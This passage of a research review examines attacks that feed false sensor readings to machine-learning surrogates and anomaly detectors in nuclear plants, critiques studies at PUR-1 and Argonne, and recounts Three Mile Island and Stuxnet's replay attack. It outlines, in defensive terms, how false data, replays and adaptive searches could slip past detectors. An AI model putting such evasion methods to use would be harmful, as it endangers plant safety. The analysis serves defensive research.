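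The experiment measures how far false inputs can shift a prediction, which matters to someone relying on it. But it doesn't distinguish a flaw in the surrogate from a correct prediction based on false inputs. Roy and colleagues prove that a surrogate accurate in both its values and its slopes must be as sensitive as the physics it approximates. If the real heat exchanger responds strongly to some quantity, a false reading of that quantity will distort even a perfect model's prediction.

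The percentages also do not translate directly into physical errors. In successful attacks, the average pressure error was between 51% and 73%, but the pressures in the training data range only from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, a spread of 4%. The errors must therefore be percentages of rescaled values, so they depend on where the scale puts zero. The paper also warns of displaced hotspots and lost safety margins, but none of the four predicted quantities is a temperature.

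### Which attacks a simple check would catch

Roy and colleagues describe the attacks as undetectable by standard validation metrics. One such check raises an alarm when an output's z-score, its distance from the usual average in standard deviations, exceeds three. Every successful attack that changed one input passed this check. Of those that changed three inputs, at most 28% passed, depending on the surrogate, and none that changed ten inputs did.

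Three-input attacks on S-DeepONet had a 94.5% success rate, but a very simple alarm would catch all the successful ones. The attacks that would evade this alarm succeeded on between 8.6% and 24.5% of samples.

Checking the inputs would catch more. Roy and colleagues argue that the altered inputs would pass standard tests for unusual combinations of values, but their calculation treats the inputs as if they were independent. In fact, the 100 wall values in every simulation follow a single curve:

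q(z) = q_max sin(πz/H)

Here z is the position along a wall of length H, and q_max is the only number that changes from one simulation to the next. If an attacker alters one of the 100 wall values, it no longer fits the curve defined by the other 99. Every successful three-input attack on S-DeepONet altered at least one wall value, so a program that fitted this curve to the inputs should detect a large change.

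The permitted range is also unrealistic near the ends of the wall. The curve falls to zero there, but the study used one average and one standard deviation for all 100 positions. The smallest permitted replacement was therefore about 6,300 watts per square metre, several times more than any value in the training data for the last few positions. The search chose these positions most often on S-DeepONet. A separate range check for each position would have rejected these changes.

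One-input attacks are harder to detect. Every such attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed one of the two inputs that describe the incoming fluid, and a false value there can't be detected by checking it against the other 101 inputs. Detecting it would require a second instrument or a comparison with measurements elsewhere in the heat exchanger. Roy and colleagues recommend protecting these inputs first, which would be cheap because there are so few.

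Random changes to three inputs within the same limits succeeded on only 1.0% of samples for S-DeepONet, which shows that the search matters. Ordinary sensor faults could still be harmful. A random choice from 102 inputs usually picks one that hardly matters, but a fault in the one important sensor could do much of the same damage without an attacker. Choi and Lee found a similar imbalance when a single failed sensor reduced their accident classifier's accuracy to 60%.

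Another proposed defence is to run several different surrogates and compare their outputs, since an attack prepared for one often fails on the others. The evidence is limited. The published percentages are consistent with samples of only 8, 11, 17 and 47 successful attacks, depending on the surrogate they were prepared for. Attacks prepared for S-DeepONet rarely worked on the other models, but those prepared for MIMONet worked twice as often on S-DeepONet as on MIMONet itself. Comparing surrogates would also not help if the false input describes a believable plant condition, because they should all give the same wrong answer.

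### A defence measured against the physics

A follow-up study, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026), corrects the problem with the success criterion by running the physics code on the altered input and measuring how far the surrogate's output is from the result. The study tested a defence on Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of a wave in a viscous fluid, rather than on a reactor component. The surrogate's input is the wave's starting shape at 64 points, and the attack adds a smooth bump that covers about 20 of them.

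The defence has two parts. A program repeatedly attacks the current surrogate, runs the physics code on the inputs that misled it most, and adds the results to the training data. A small autoencoder cleans each input before the surrogate uses it. With 600 simulations for each method, ordinary training gave an error of 3.27% on clean inputs and 12.15% under attack. The combined defence reduced these errors to 1.21% and 0.83%.

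The second figure is suspiciously good. The attacker can choose a bump of zero height, which leaves the input unchanged, so the worst error under attack should never be lower than the clean error on the same examples. Either the two figures come from different examples or the search did not find the most damaging bumps. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, who call their results preliminary, also trained and tested against the same kind of attack and ran each experiment only once.

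Adding random bumps to the training data reduced the error under attack to 4.53%. This probably worked because the attacker can choose only the position and height of a bump. Random examples can cover two choices fairly well, but not hundreds of independent changes.

The defence also differs from ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when its input is altered and would be dangerous if the change were real. Training on the physics code's answer teaches the surrogate to respond correctly to whatever input it receives. This can therefore remove exaggerated responses, but even a surrogate that follows the physics perfectly will misrepresent the plant's state if a sensor has been spoofed.

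Developers can also try to detect when a surrogate's predictions are likely to be unreliable. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) tests this on 1,100 simulated accident scenarios without an attacker. The surrogate's error tended to be larger when the accident course it predicted was further from the training data, so the method sends distant cases to the full physics code. This could help with unfamiliar accidents. However, an attacker could look for false inputs that keep the predicted course close to the training data. Even if the full code were run on false inputs, its results would again not match the real plant.

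### The missing attack on an accident classifier

Recent attack research in the nuclear field has not filled the gap that KAERI's plan left. Kim, Kim and Euom (2025) presented *Explainable Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Function Extraction Attacks* to the Korean Nuclear Society, but their target was an anomaly detector for an industrial test system with turbines, boilers and water treatment. The detector monitored 87 signals and showed operators which ones contributed to each decision.

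In Kim, Kim and Euom's study, the attacker already has access to the data that feed the detector. The attacker alters the data, records the detector's answers and explanations, and uses them to train a copy that can be used to prepare further attacks. The study compared three kinds of network by how often the copy agreed with the original on 284,400 test readings, and found no large difference. Agreement can be misleading if most readings are normal, because a copy that always answered "normal" would often agree too. The study describes no comparison with copies trained without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

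The risk still applies to diagnosis displays, because the candidate accidents and confidence levels on Cho and Lee's proposed screen would give an attacker more information than a single diagnosis does. Hiding this information would make the model somewhat harder to copy, but the loss to operators would outweigh that benefit, so it makes more sense to restrict who can record it.

An attack on an accident classifier would not require new methods. The attacks from the chemical-plant benchmark could run on a classifier like Fang and colleagues', which already confuses some tube ruptures with loss-of-coolant accidents. KAERI has a diagnosis module, simulators and a list of attacks to try. The most informative experiments would measure how often an attacker could make the classifier mistake a tube rupture for a loss-of-coolant accident, how many signals the attacker would have to alter, and whether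 the attack is easier in the first minutes, when the symptoms are faint.

The test should also include KAERI's signal-validation module, which may catch or repair an altered reading before diagnosis begins. Attacking the diagnosis module alone could make the system look weaker than it is.

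## Detecting falsified signals on simulators and a research reactor

A check like KAERI's signal validation could catch false readings before they reach the diagnosis module. Several groups have tested such checks without connecting them to a fault-diagnosis model. They train an anomaly detector on genuine readings, then test whether false ones raise an alarm. Two South Korean groups used simulated power plants, and a group at Purdue University used recordings from a real reactor.

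### Simulated power plants

A detector trained only on normal operation raises an alarm at real accidents as well as at false data. Bae, Shin and Lee (2024), in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Detection of Manipulation Attacks*, avoided this by training their detector on accidents. They collected 1,153 simulator records of loss-of-coolant accidents, tube ruptures and unnecessary scrams, more than 600 hours in all. The detector treats genuine readings from these events as normal, so it should raise an alarm only at readings that fit none of them, though a real accident of a different kind might still trigger one.

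Their first detector, a plain autoencoder reading 24 signals, caught most of the false data. However, it sometimes reproduced falsified signals so accurately that the residual stayed low for a while. In those cases, the three numbers into which the autoencoder had compressed the readings lay far from those of any genuine record. Bae and colleagues therefore built a second detector that also monitors the compressed numbers. It combines them with two measures of the residual into a list of five numbers, z, and describes the spread of z in the training data with eight overlapping bell curves. The alarm depends on a quantity called the energy:

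E(z) = −log Σₖ φₖ N(z; μₖ, Cₖ), for k from 1 to 8

Each bell curve N has a centre μₖ, a covariance Cₖ and a weight φₖ. The energy is high where genuine data are rare. The second statistic in Ma and colleagues' analysis works on the same principle.

Bae and colleagues set each detector's alarm threshold so that 1% of the training readings exceeded it, then compared the detectors on two falsified records. In one, the false data swapped the water levels of the healthy and damaged steam generators, which could lead operators to isolate the wrong generator. The energy alarm came 100 seconds before the residual alarm. It also came first in the other record, where one reading stuck at zero after an unnecessary scram.

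Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the study has no false-alarm rate for new records. At one reading a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour. The detector also cannot distinguish tampering from a failed sensor, so Bae and colleagues recommend checking its alarms against network traffic.

*Anomaly Detection and Analysis in Nuclear Power Plants* (Chaudhary, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests a neural network on Asherah, a simulated pressurised water reactor that the University of São Paulo developed with the International Atomic Energy Agency for security research. The network reads ten time steps and predicts the next value of every signal. It raises an alarm when its prediction error exceeds three times the largest error seen in training. In each of three attacks, it had a recall of 1.0 and a false-alarm rate of zero. It raised the alarm at once,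 while the simulated protection system took 3, 18 and 54 seconds to shut the reactor down.

These attacks altered the commands to two pumps and a valve but did not change the sensor readings. The readings correctly showed that equipment had suddenly stopped or opened, so the experiment tested the detection of abrupt faults, not of false data. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the perfect scores may be due to a small data set without noise. A more complex network also detected all three attacks immediately, which suggests that the test was too easy to show which network was better.

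*iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a testbed in which a false reading travels through real equipment. The experimenters changed a cooling-water temperature in a simulator from about 15 °C to 200 °C. The false value passed through an industrial controller to a digital twin, which marked the sensor in red. The test shows how a false value spreads, but even a simple range check would catch an error that large.

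### A false shutdown at a 10-kilowatt reactor

Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat. It was the first reactor in the United States licensed to run with fully digital instruments and controls, and a workstation records more than 2,000 parameters from it every second. The core sits in a pool of water that circulates naturally, and operators change the power by moving three control rods. The signals come from a real reactor, but the relations between them are much simpler than in a power plant.

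Dahm and colleagues tested a false shutdown, in which altered signals show a scram while the reactor stays at high power. They trained several neural networks on data from genuine operation and chose one. It uses the last 30 seconds of eight signals to forecast the neutron count, a measure of reactor power, five seconds ahead. The residual is the difference between the forecast and the reported count, as a fraction of the count's full range.

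They then built three falsified data sets, with one, two and five false signals. Each false scram consists of about two minutes of genuine operation followed by 70 seconds of data from a real shutdown, with a ten-second blend between them. The table gives the share of seconds that the detector labelled correctly.

| Alarm rule | Normal operation | Fast transients | Real scrams | Falsified sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
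| Residual above 0.01 | 87.8% | 97.2% | 86.0% | 75–76% |
| Residual above 0.05 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 75–77% |
| Residual above 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.3% | 72–73% |
| Residual above 0.2 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Rolling averages | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 93% |

The results in the first four rows are weaker than they look, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 66% accurate. That is the same as the 0.2 threshold and at most 11 points below the best of the other three. The 66% comes from the last method's published accuracy and recall, which imply that about 34% of the seconds in the falsified sets count as false.

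The rolling averages smooth the residual over the last w seconds:

r̄_w(t) = (1/w) Σ |r(t − i)|, for i from 0 to w − 1

The detector raises an alarm if the five-second average exceeds 0.07 or the 60-second average exceeds 0.04. The short window responds quickly to a large, sudden error, and the long one picks up smaller errors that persist. On the falsified sets, every alarm was correct (a precision of 1), and the detector flagged about 81% of the false seconds (a recall of about 0.81). It detected every false scram once the reported power began to fall. Most of the missed seconds came at the start, so the delay was probably about 13 seconds.

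Part of the improvement may come from keeping an alarm on after the residual has fallen. Suppose the residual is 0.5 for six seconds and then returns to zero. The 60-second average reaches 0.05 and stays above 0.04 for most of the next minute. That would cover most of a 70-second false scram in this test.

The rolling averages' memory also prolongs false alarms. Dahm and colleagues write that the averages improved accuracy on every data set, but the simple threshold of 0.1 gave fewer false alarms on all three genuine data sets. In normal operation, the averages raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.8% of seconds, or about 46 seconds in a typical 94-minute run.

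The perfect precision also depends on the test data, a third of which was falsified. If only one run in every 100 included such an attack, the detector would produce about 57 seconds of correct alarms and 4,600 seconds of false ones over those 100 runs. Operators would have good reason to doubt any single alarm.

### Finding which readings are false

An alarm is more useful if it points to the signals responsible. Dahm and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the signals and the result is the size of the residual. The method replaces some signals with a baseline, notes how the residual changes, and repeats this for different combinations. The Shapley value of signal j is its average effect:

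φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other signals, p is the number of signals, and f(S) is the residual when only the signals in S show their actual readings.

In an invented example with two signals, A and B, the residual is 0 with both at baseline, 0.3 with only A live, 0.1 with only B live, and 0.6 with both live. A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.4. B adds 0.1 or 0.3 in the same two cases, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the whole residual of 0.6.

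Dahm and colleagues grouped each signal's readings into short windows because treating every second of every signal as a separate player would require far too many combinations. They used a reactor holding its current power with its rods still as the baseline. An average over all past operation would have been misleading because it could imply a sudden jump to a different power.

In the false scrams, the other falsified signals tended to have negative values, because their changes matched the falling neutron count and made the residual smaller. The genuine signals had values near zero. The method therefore shows which signals move together with the false count. Dahm and colleagues describe this as a pattern in averaged values and don't report how often the method identified signals correctly. Vasili and colleagues' objection about an attacker who also falsifies the forecast signal seems misplaced,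 because that signal was false in all three data sets.

Dahm and colleagues also wrote three consistency rules from their knowledge of the reactor. The neutron count must agree with its separately reported rate of change. That rate should not vary widely while no rod is moving. A rod's reported position must change when an indicator shows the rod moving, and only then. Two violations in a row count as falsification. The table gives the share of flagged seconds that broke each rule.

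| Consistency rule | 1 false signal | 2 false signals | 5 false signals | Normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count and its rate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Rate and rod movement | 0% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Rod position and rod movement | 0% | 0% | 94.0% | 0.5% |

Falsifying each additional type of signal satisfied one rule but violated another. A false count alone contradicted its rate. When the rate was also falsified, the two agreed, but the power appeared to fall without any rod moving. When the rod positions were falsified too, they contradicted the movement indicators. The rule linking power changes to rod movement caught only a quarter of the flagged seconds, probably because the rate varies mainly while the reported power is falling.

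These rules are useful for separating contradictory readings from real changes in the reactor, but they do not show whether a person or a fault caused the contradiction. Dahm and colleagues go too far in concluding that an event that breaks the rules cannot be an equipment malfunction. A failing neutron counter's readings would also fail to match the reported rate, and a faulty position sensor's readings would not match the movement indicator. The researchers compared the false scrams with ordinary transients and real scrams but not with broken sensors, and they leave sensor drift to future work.

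In *Machine Learning Approach to Industrial Control System Health Monitoring and Cyber Security*, Ayodeji and Liu make the same point about detectors in general, and argue that systems designed without considering it will raise too many false alarms. They note that pressurised water reactors use boric acid to adjust their power, and change it in response to grid demand. The rule linking power to rod movement works well at PUR-1, but a power plant would need a more complicated version.

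### A real shutdown behind old readings

Vasili and colleagues tested the opposite deception, in which the reactor scrams but replayed readings show it still running at steady power. They used nine signals from PUR-1 and replaced between one and six of them. In each test a 20-second recording played five times in a row, covering the first 100 seconds of the scram.

Their detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs the last ten seconds of all nine signals. They first trained it on full operating runs, but these did not prepare it for the extreme changes in a scram, so they continued training it on recordings of real scrams. The table shows how its accuracy depends on the alarm threshold.

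| Threshold | Genuine data | 1 signal replayed | 2 signals replayed | 3 to 6 signals replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 97% | 97–98% |
| 0.20 | 98% | 88% | 97% | 97–98% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

Each falsified record lasts about 800 seconds, of which 100 are replayed. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 87.5% of the time, so the tested detector may miss almost all the replayed signals at a threshold of 0.20. At 0.15, its 96% accuracy means that it misclassifies about 32 seconds of the record. If those errors all fell within the replayed portion, it would miss about a third of the attack.

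Vasili and colleagues favour a threshold of 0.15, which works well in every column. They acknowledge that engineers would normally have only genuine data to choose a threshold with. On that data, 0.20 and 0.25 look slightly better, but an engineer who chose either would have lost much of the protection against a single false signal.

After an alarm, Shapley values identify the replayed signals. The method correctly flagged each one for 95% to 99% of its duration, and the number of signals flagged matched the number replayed in all six tests. It could not identify them for about the first ten seconds, before the true and false readings had separated. It also kept flagging them for about ten seconds after the replay ended, because each value is an average over a ten-second window.

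To get this result, Vasili and colleagues had to use the expected course of a scram as the baseline, updating it second by second. A signal that stayed high when it should have fallen then received a large positive value. With the steady-power baseline from the earlier study, the false signal would have received a value near zero, because replacing a replayed steady signal with another steady signal changes almost nothing.

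This method works only for events whose course the operators can predict, and only if the system has registered that the event has begun. In that case, a much simpler method might do as well, such as subtracting the expected curve from each signal and flagging the signals that differ from it. The study does not compare the two methods.

The expected curve can also be wrong. If the control rods failed to drop, genuine power readings would stay high too, and the method could label them falsified when they were evidence of a failed shutdown. The rod-movement indicators might distinguish the two cases, but none of the tests included such a failure.

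Vasili and colleagues also suggest that the repeating pattern in the Shapley values distinguishes a replay from other kinds of false data. The pattern repeats because their test played one short recording five times. A longer recording would not repeat, and a frozen sensor would also stay high throughout the scram.

### How far the recordings support the claims

The Purdue data sets cover many seconds of operation but few events. The published lengths imply about eight false scrams in each of Dahm and colleagues' sets. Vasili and colleagues had 24 real scrams, used 20 for training and 4 for validation, and describe no others for testing. Their six falsified records differ mainly in the number of signals replaced, so they are more like six versions of one test than six independent tests.

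Both groups added the false data to existing recordings, so they knew exactly which readings were false and put nobody at risk. This method left out the operators, who might have noticed something odd or responded to the false display by changing the real state of the reactor. It also makes detection harder in one respect than it would be in practice, because a real injection may delay the data slightly, and Dahm and colleagues suggest using such delays as another sign of an attack.

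The three indicators of rod movement stayed genuine in every test. Vasili and colleagues left them unchanged so that the detector could pick up the contradiction with the falsified signals, while Dahm and colleagues reasoned that operators don't actively watch them. These indicators still reflected the reactor's current state, and replaying every signal would have removed that information. The results are therefore consistent with the theory of replay attacks, and they show that even a few readings the attacker can't alter can be valuable for detection.

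Dahm and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the detector. The false data represent what someone might prepare to deceive a console operator, and they were not adjusted to keep the residual low. A recall of 81% or an accuracy of 97% on such data therefore does not predict performance against an adaptive attacker.

### Noise, network traffic and the digital twin

The Purdue group has also looked for evidence beyond forecasts and reconstructions. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Gkouliaras and others that examines the electronic noise in each signal. Abnormal noise may indicate false data, interference or a failing sensor.

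The random noise in a neutron count is about the square root of the count, so a genuine count of 10,000 varies by about 100 and one of 1,000 by about 32. Scaling the first signal down by a factor of ten would produce a count of 1,000 that varied by only about 10. A replay keeps the noise of the original recording, so checking the noise would detect it only if the noise of the live signal had since changed.

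The computer network is another source of evidence. In *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025), Dahm, Vasili and colleagues combined plant signals with network data during staged events at PUR-1. Two classifiers based on decision trees scored 100%, while three simpler ones scored between 60% and 80%. The combined data separated normal from abnormal states, but identifying the type of event was harder. Plant and network data arrive at different rates, and an attack that floods the network can interrupt the collection of plant signals.

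This work grew out of a project for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The project's final report is *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues, 2024). The project identified nine possible uses of machine learning and fully implemented one of them with PUR-1 data, according to Purdue University's *US NRC publishes Purdue nuclear project report on advancing nuclear cybersecurity*.

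The 2026 digital twin combines these methods on live data. Readings leave the reactor's network through a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. Any commands from the twin go to a separate rod in the reactor pool. This rod has its own controller and changes the neutron count slightly. The diode stops the twin from interfering with the reactor's controls, but it does not ensure that the outgoing readings are true. The separate rod could in principle supply a watermark, since the reactor's own detectors register its movements.

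Theos and colleagues include a chi-squared test on the residuals of a Kalman filter. Their example sets the false-alarm probability at 5%, which would mean 180 false alarms an hour at one reading a second, so they propose adding a margin and counting alarms over time.

Over a full operating cycle, the twin's predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. Smaller falsifications would be hard to detect using this prediction. Theos and colleagues say that the twin still needs more comprehensive defences.

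### Weaker results from a sodium loop

Another experiment with real data was much less successful. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) used a loop of hot liquid sodium at Argonne National Laboratory, which imitates parts of a sodium-cooled reactor but contains no nuclear fuel. They altered copies of a month of data from 214 sensors and control settings, and tested four detectors on 15 kinds of attack at five strengths.

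On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors averaged between 0.58 and 0.785. The best one measured abrupt changes in the statistics of each signal. The autoencoder, the type of model that worked so well at PUR-1, scored lowest. The detectors averaged 0.643 on replayed data and 0.592 on data made slightly noisier and less precise, partly because such changes resemble the effects of sensor ageing.

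The gap has several likely causes. The false scrams at PUR-1 changed the reported power drastically and contradicted a few closely related signals. Many of the alterations at Argonne were tiny, and the weakest had 1% of the strength of the strongest. The detectors received one reading every 30 seconds, while the weakest replay lasted only 18 seconds and the longest delay was a single 30-second step. Some of these changes were undetectable, which lowers the averages.

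That does not explain everything, because stronger attacks were often no easier to detect. The published averages are also somewhat uncertain, because another account of the work, *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework*, gives the same score for the best detector, 0.785, but from 243 tests of 12 kinds of attack instead of 300 tests of 15. Even so, the Argonne results suggest that 95% accuracy at one small reactor may not carry over to other equipment and less obvious attacks.

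### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Nuclear researchers Abdel-Khalik, Bertino and Sundaram assume a stronger attacker, a state-sponsored group that can obtain a plant's raw data and falsify readings without triggering ordinary anomaly detection. Li, Sundaram and colleagues developed a method for finding the small deviations that such an attacker might introduce, and tried it on a simulated reactor (*Real-Time Monitoring for Detection of Adversarial Subtle Process Variations*, 2022).

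A comparable test on the PUR-1 recordings would give the attacker the trained model, its thresholds and the consistency rules. A search program would then look for the most misleading false readings that raise no alarm. For a set A of signals under the attacker's control, the result would be a version of the attack capability described earlier, measured on the readings:

C(A) = max ‖ΔX(t)‖, over all false data on A that raise no alarm

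The detector would be good enough for set A if a deviation of size C(A) were harmless. The experimenters should repeat the search for other sets, including some with the rod-movement indicators. The results would show which readings most need a separate, protected route to the detector.

The search would have to include gradual changes. Dahm and colleagues' network forecasts the neutron count partly from earlier reported counts, so its forecast may follow a slowly changing false signal. The residual would then depend more on how fast the false count changes than on how far it is from the true count. The experimenters should also use several search methods because, as with the heat-exchanger surrogates, one method may miss attacks that another finds.

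The test would need genuine scrams that were not used in training, and real or simulated sensor faults to measure how often the system misclassifies a fault as an attack. It should also count false alarms over months of ordinary operation. These tests could use copies of the data, as the existing experiments did. A later trial could show the false readings to operators in a training simulator and measure whether they notice the deception before the detector flags it and whether they believe its alarm.

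## What has happened at real plants

Operators have trusted misleading indications and dismissed accurate ones even when no attacker was trying to deceive them. The best-known case is the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Reactors have since had computer infections and network failures, but the clearest case of deliberately falsified readings occurred at a uranium enrichment plant.

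### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the primary circuit rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to lower it, and the reactor scrammed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. Primary water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a second valve in the same line, and about half of the core melted.

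| What the instruments showed | What was true | How staff read it |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's panel light went out | The valve had received the command to close but was still open | The valve had closed |
| The pressurizer's water level was high and rising | The rest of the circuit was losing water | The circuit had too much water |
| The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot | Steam and water were flowing through it | A small, familiar leak was heating the pipe |
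| Some temperature sensors in the core read above 1,000 °C | Parts of the core were far too hot | The sensors were unreliable |
| Pressure in the containment building jumped briefly that afternoon | Hydrogen from the damaged core had burned | The instrument had an electrical fault |

The level reading did the most harm. Because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, the pressure fell without the level falling. Water elsewhere in the circuit then began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge measured the pressurizer level correctly, but no instrument measured how much water covered the core. Emergency injection had started automatically, but the operators cut it back within five minutes because they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely.

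A fault-diagnosis model could have made the same mistakes. In most simulated pipe breaks, pressure and pressurizer level fall together, so a classifier trained only on those might not recognise a leak in which the level rises. If its simulator recorded the valve's real position, the classifier would also learn to rely on a signal that, in the plant, showed only the position the valve had been commanded to take. A signal-validation module like KAERI's might replace the extreme core temperatures with more typical values, much as the staff discounted them. A consistency check would have been more likely to detect the open valve, because a closed valve does not explain both a hot pipe downstream and a steady loss of pressure.

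The same kind of valve had already stuck open on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. The level rose there too, and the operators also cut back the injection, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at only 9% power and was not damaged. The Three Mile Island crew was not warned about the event. Developers who train models only on simulated accidents could likewise overlook such events, although a model may learn more from one real record of an unusual leak than from another hundred simulated pipe breaks.

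### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant has no reactor. It separates uranium isotopes in thousands of centrifuges, and Stuxnet interfered with the equipment that controlled them. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of them.

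One version of Stuxnet also carried out a replay attack. According to a 2013 analysis by the control-system specialist Ralph Langner, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and repeated them while it disturbed the process. The operators' screens showed a healthy plant, and the plant's own control programs also received the old readings. Vasili and colleagues' test at Purdue, which looped a 20-second recording, closely resembles this real attack.

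Stuxnet shows that an attacker can reach a nuclear facility's control equipment and falsify its readings for long enough to do damage. This does not mean such attacks are easy, since Stuxnet's builders needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant, and most analysts believe they worked for governments. The builders also did not have to get past a learned anomaly detector, so the case provides no evidence about how well one would have worked.

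### Computer incidents at reactors

The incidents at nuclear power plants and their operating companies were less serious, and in one, nobody has established that there was an attacker.

| Place and date | What was affected | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, United States, January 2003 | Monitoring computers | Two systems unavailable for hours |
| Browns Ferry Unit 3, United States, August 2006 | Control systems | Pumps stopped and operators scrammed the reactor |
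| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, South Korea, December 2014 | Office systems | Stolen documents appeared online |
| Gundremmingen, Germany, April 2016 | A computer linked to fuel-handling equipment, and office storage devices | None reported on operation |
| Kudankulam, India, September 2019 | An office computer | None reported on the plant |

At Davis-Besse, the Slammer worm, which was spreading across the internet, flooded the plant's network with traffic. The display that summarises the reactor's main safety readings was unavailable for almost five hours, and the plant's process computer was unavailable for about six. The reactor had already been shut down for months, and older analogue instruments still worked. The worm did not falsify any readings. Software that depended on those computers would have lost its data, which is much easier to notice than false data.

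On 19 August 2006, while Browns Ferry Unit 3 was running, the controllers of two large water pumps stopped responding. The pumps stopped, and the operators manually scrammed the reactor. The owner attributed the failure to excess traffic on the plant's network but could not establish what had caused the traffic. A faulty device on the same network was one possible source. An attacker could produce the same symptoms, so the event shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from a malfunction afterward.

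In the South Korean case, the intruders published plant drawings, manuals and employees' details, and demanded that the company shut down three reactors. The company said its control systems were unaffected, and prosecutors later blamed North Korea. Stolen drawings could help an attacker build a more accurate simulation of the plant and train a substitute model on its data, although they do not give access to the plant's sensor data.

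The owner of the Gundremmingen plant found common malware on a computer with no internet connection, which displayed data about equipment for moving fuel rods, and on 18 removable drives used mainly in its offices. The infection is a reason for caution about Park and Koo's argument that closed networks make attacks very unlikely, but it shows only that unwanted software can get into an isolated system. This malware needed the internet for most of its functions, and falsifying readings convincingly would take much more than an accidental infection.

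On 29 October 2019, an official at the Kudankulam plant denied that an attack had taken place. The next day, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India confirmed that malware had infected a computer on its administrative network, which it said was separate from the plant's critical systems. India's national computer emergency team had told the company about the malware on 4 September.

### What AI does in plants now

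Most of the 94 US reactors adopted some form of AI in 2026, according to an October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article's two main examples are language models that help staff find and prepare documents. Although it describes the plants as bringing AI into their "operations", it says these models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

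The California company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August with three industry organisations. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way to search the enormous collections of documents that plants keep. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, the pilot lasted six months and early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Another company, Nuclearn, makes products that help staff complete regulatory paperwork or find out how a plant solved an earlier problem. It counts more than 65 US partners.

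Individual plants and owners have similar tools. Diablo Canyon in California installed an Atomic Canyon product in November 2024, and The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that the plant would use AI to comply with regulations. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* describes in-house assistants at Southern Nuclear, built on Microsoft Copilot, that give maintenance planners, engineers and technicians the information they need for a job.

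None of these assistants is described as reading live sensor signals, so sensor spoofing should not affect them directly. They can still influence a diagnosis, because an engineer who asks how the plant handled a similar fault may start with whatever explanation the search returns. A false or outdated maintenance record could then mislead the engineer even if every sensor were working properly.

Fewer tools monitor equipment. *Nuclear’s comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI*, from the consultancy Verdantix, describes a pilot at Constellation's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania in which a tool developed with Blue Wave AI Labs flagged miscalibrated sensors before they caused costly reductions in power. Constellation is extending the pilot to its other plants. This is useful evidence that machine-learning tools can find degraded sensors outside a simulator. However, Verdantix describes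 a commercial success and gives no rate of missed faults or false alarms. Finding a calibration error is also a different task from resisting someone who imitates one.

The closest US tool to a control-room diagnosis system is PRO-AID, the Argonne program that checks measurements against physical laws. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* describes a version that monitors a plant in real time, identifies possible faults, and uses a language model to explain them to staff. No commercial nuclear plant was using it in April 2025. KAERI's system, which would also advise the control room, is still a prototype. The 2026 accounts of US plants describe no tools that identify faults for control-room operators.

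That may change, because owners are under pressure to run plants with fewer people. Richard Vilim, a senior nuclear engineer at Argonne, says that if a machine takes over some lower-level work, an owner need not replace every employee who retires. He also expects owners to save money by monitoring several plants from one central office, Slashdot reports. Readings would then travel further before anyone saw them, giving attackers more places to alter them, and fewer people at the plant could check a suspicious value against the equipment itself.

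Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Human control limits what a wrong answer can do by itself, but it offers less protection against a convincing wrong diagnosis. People also made the decisions at Three Mile Island, based on what they thought the instruments meant.

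### What governments expect

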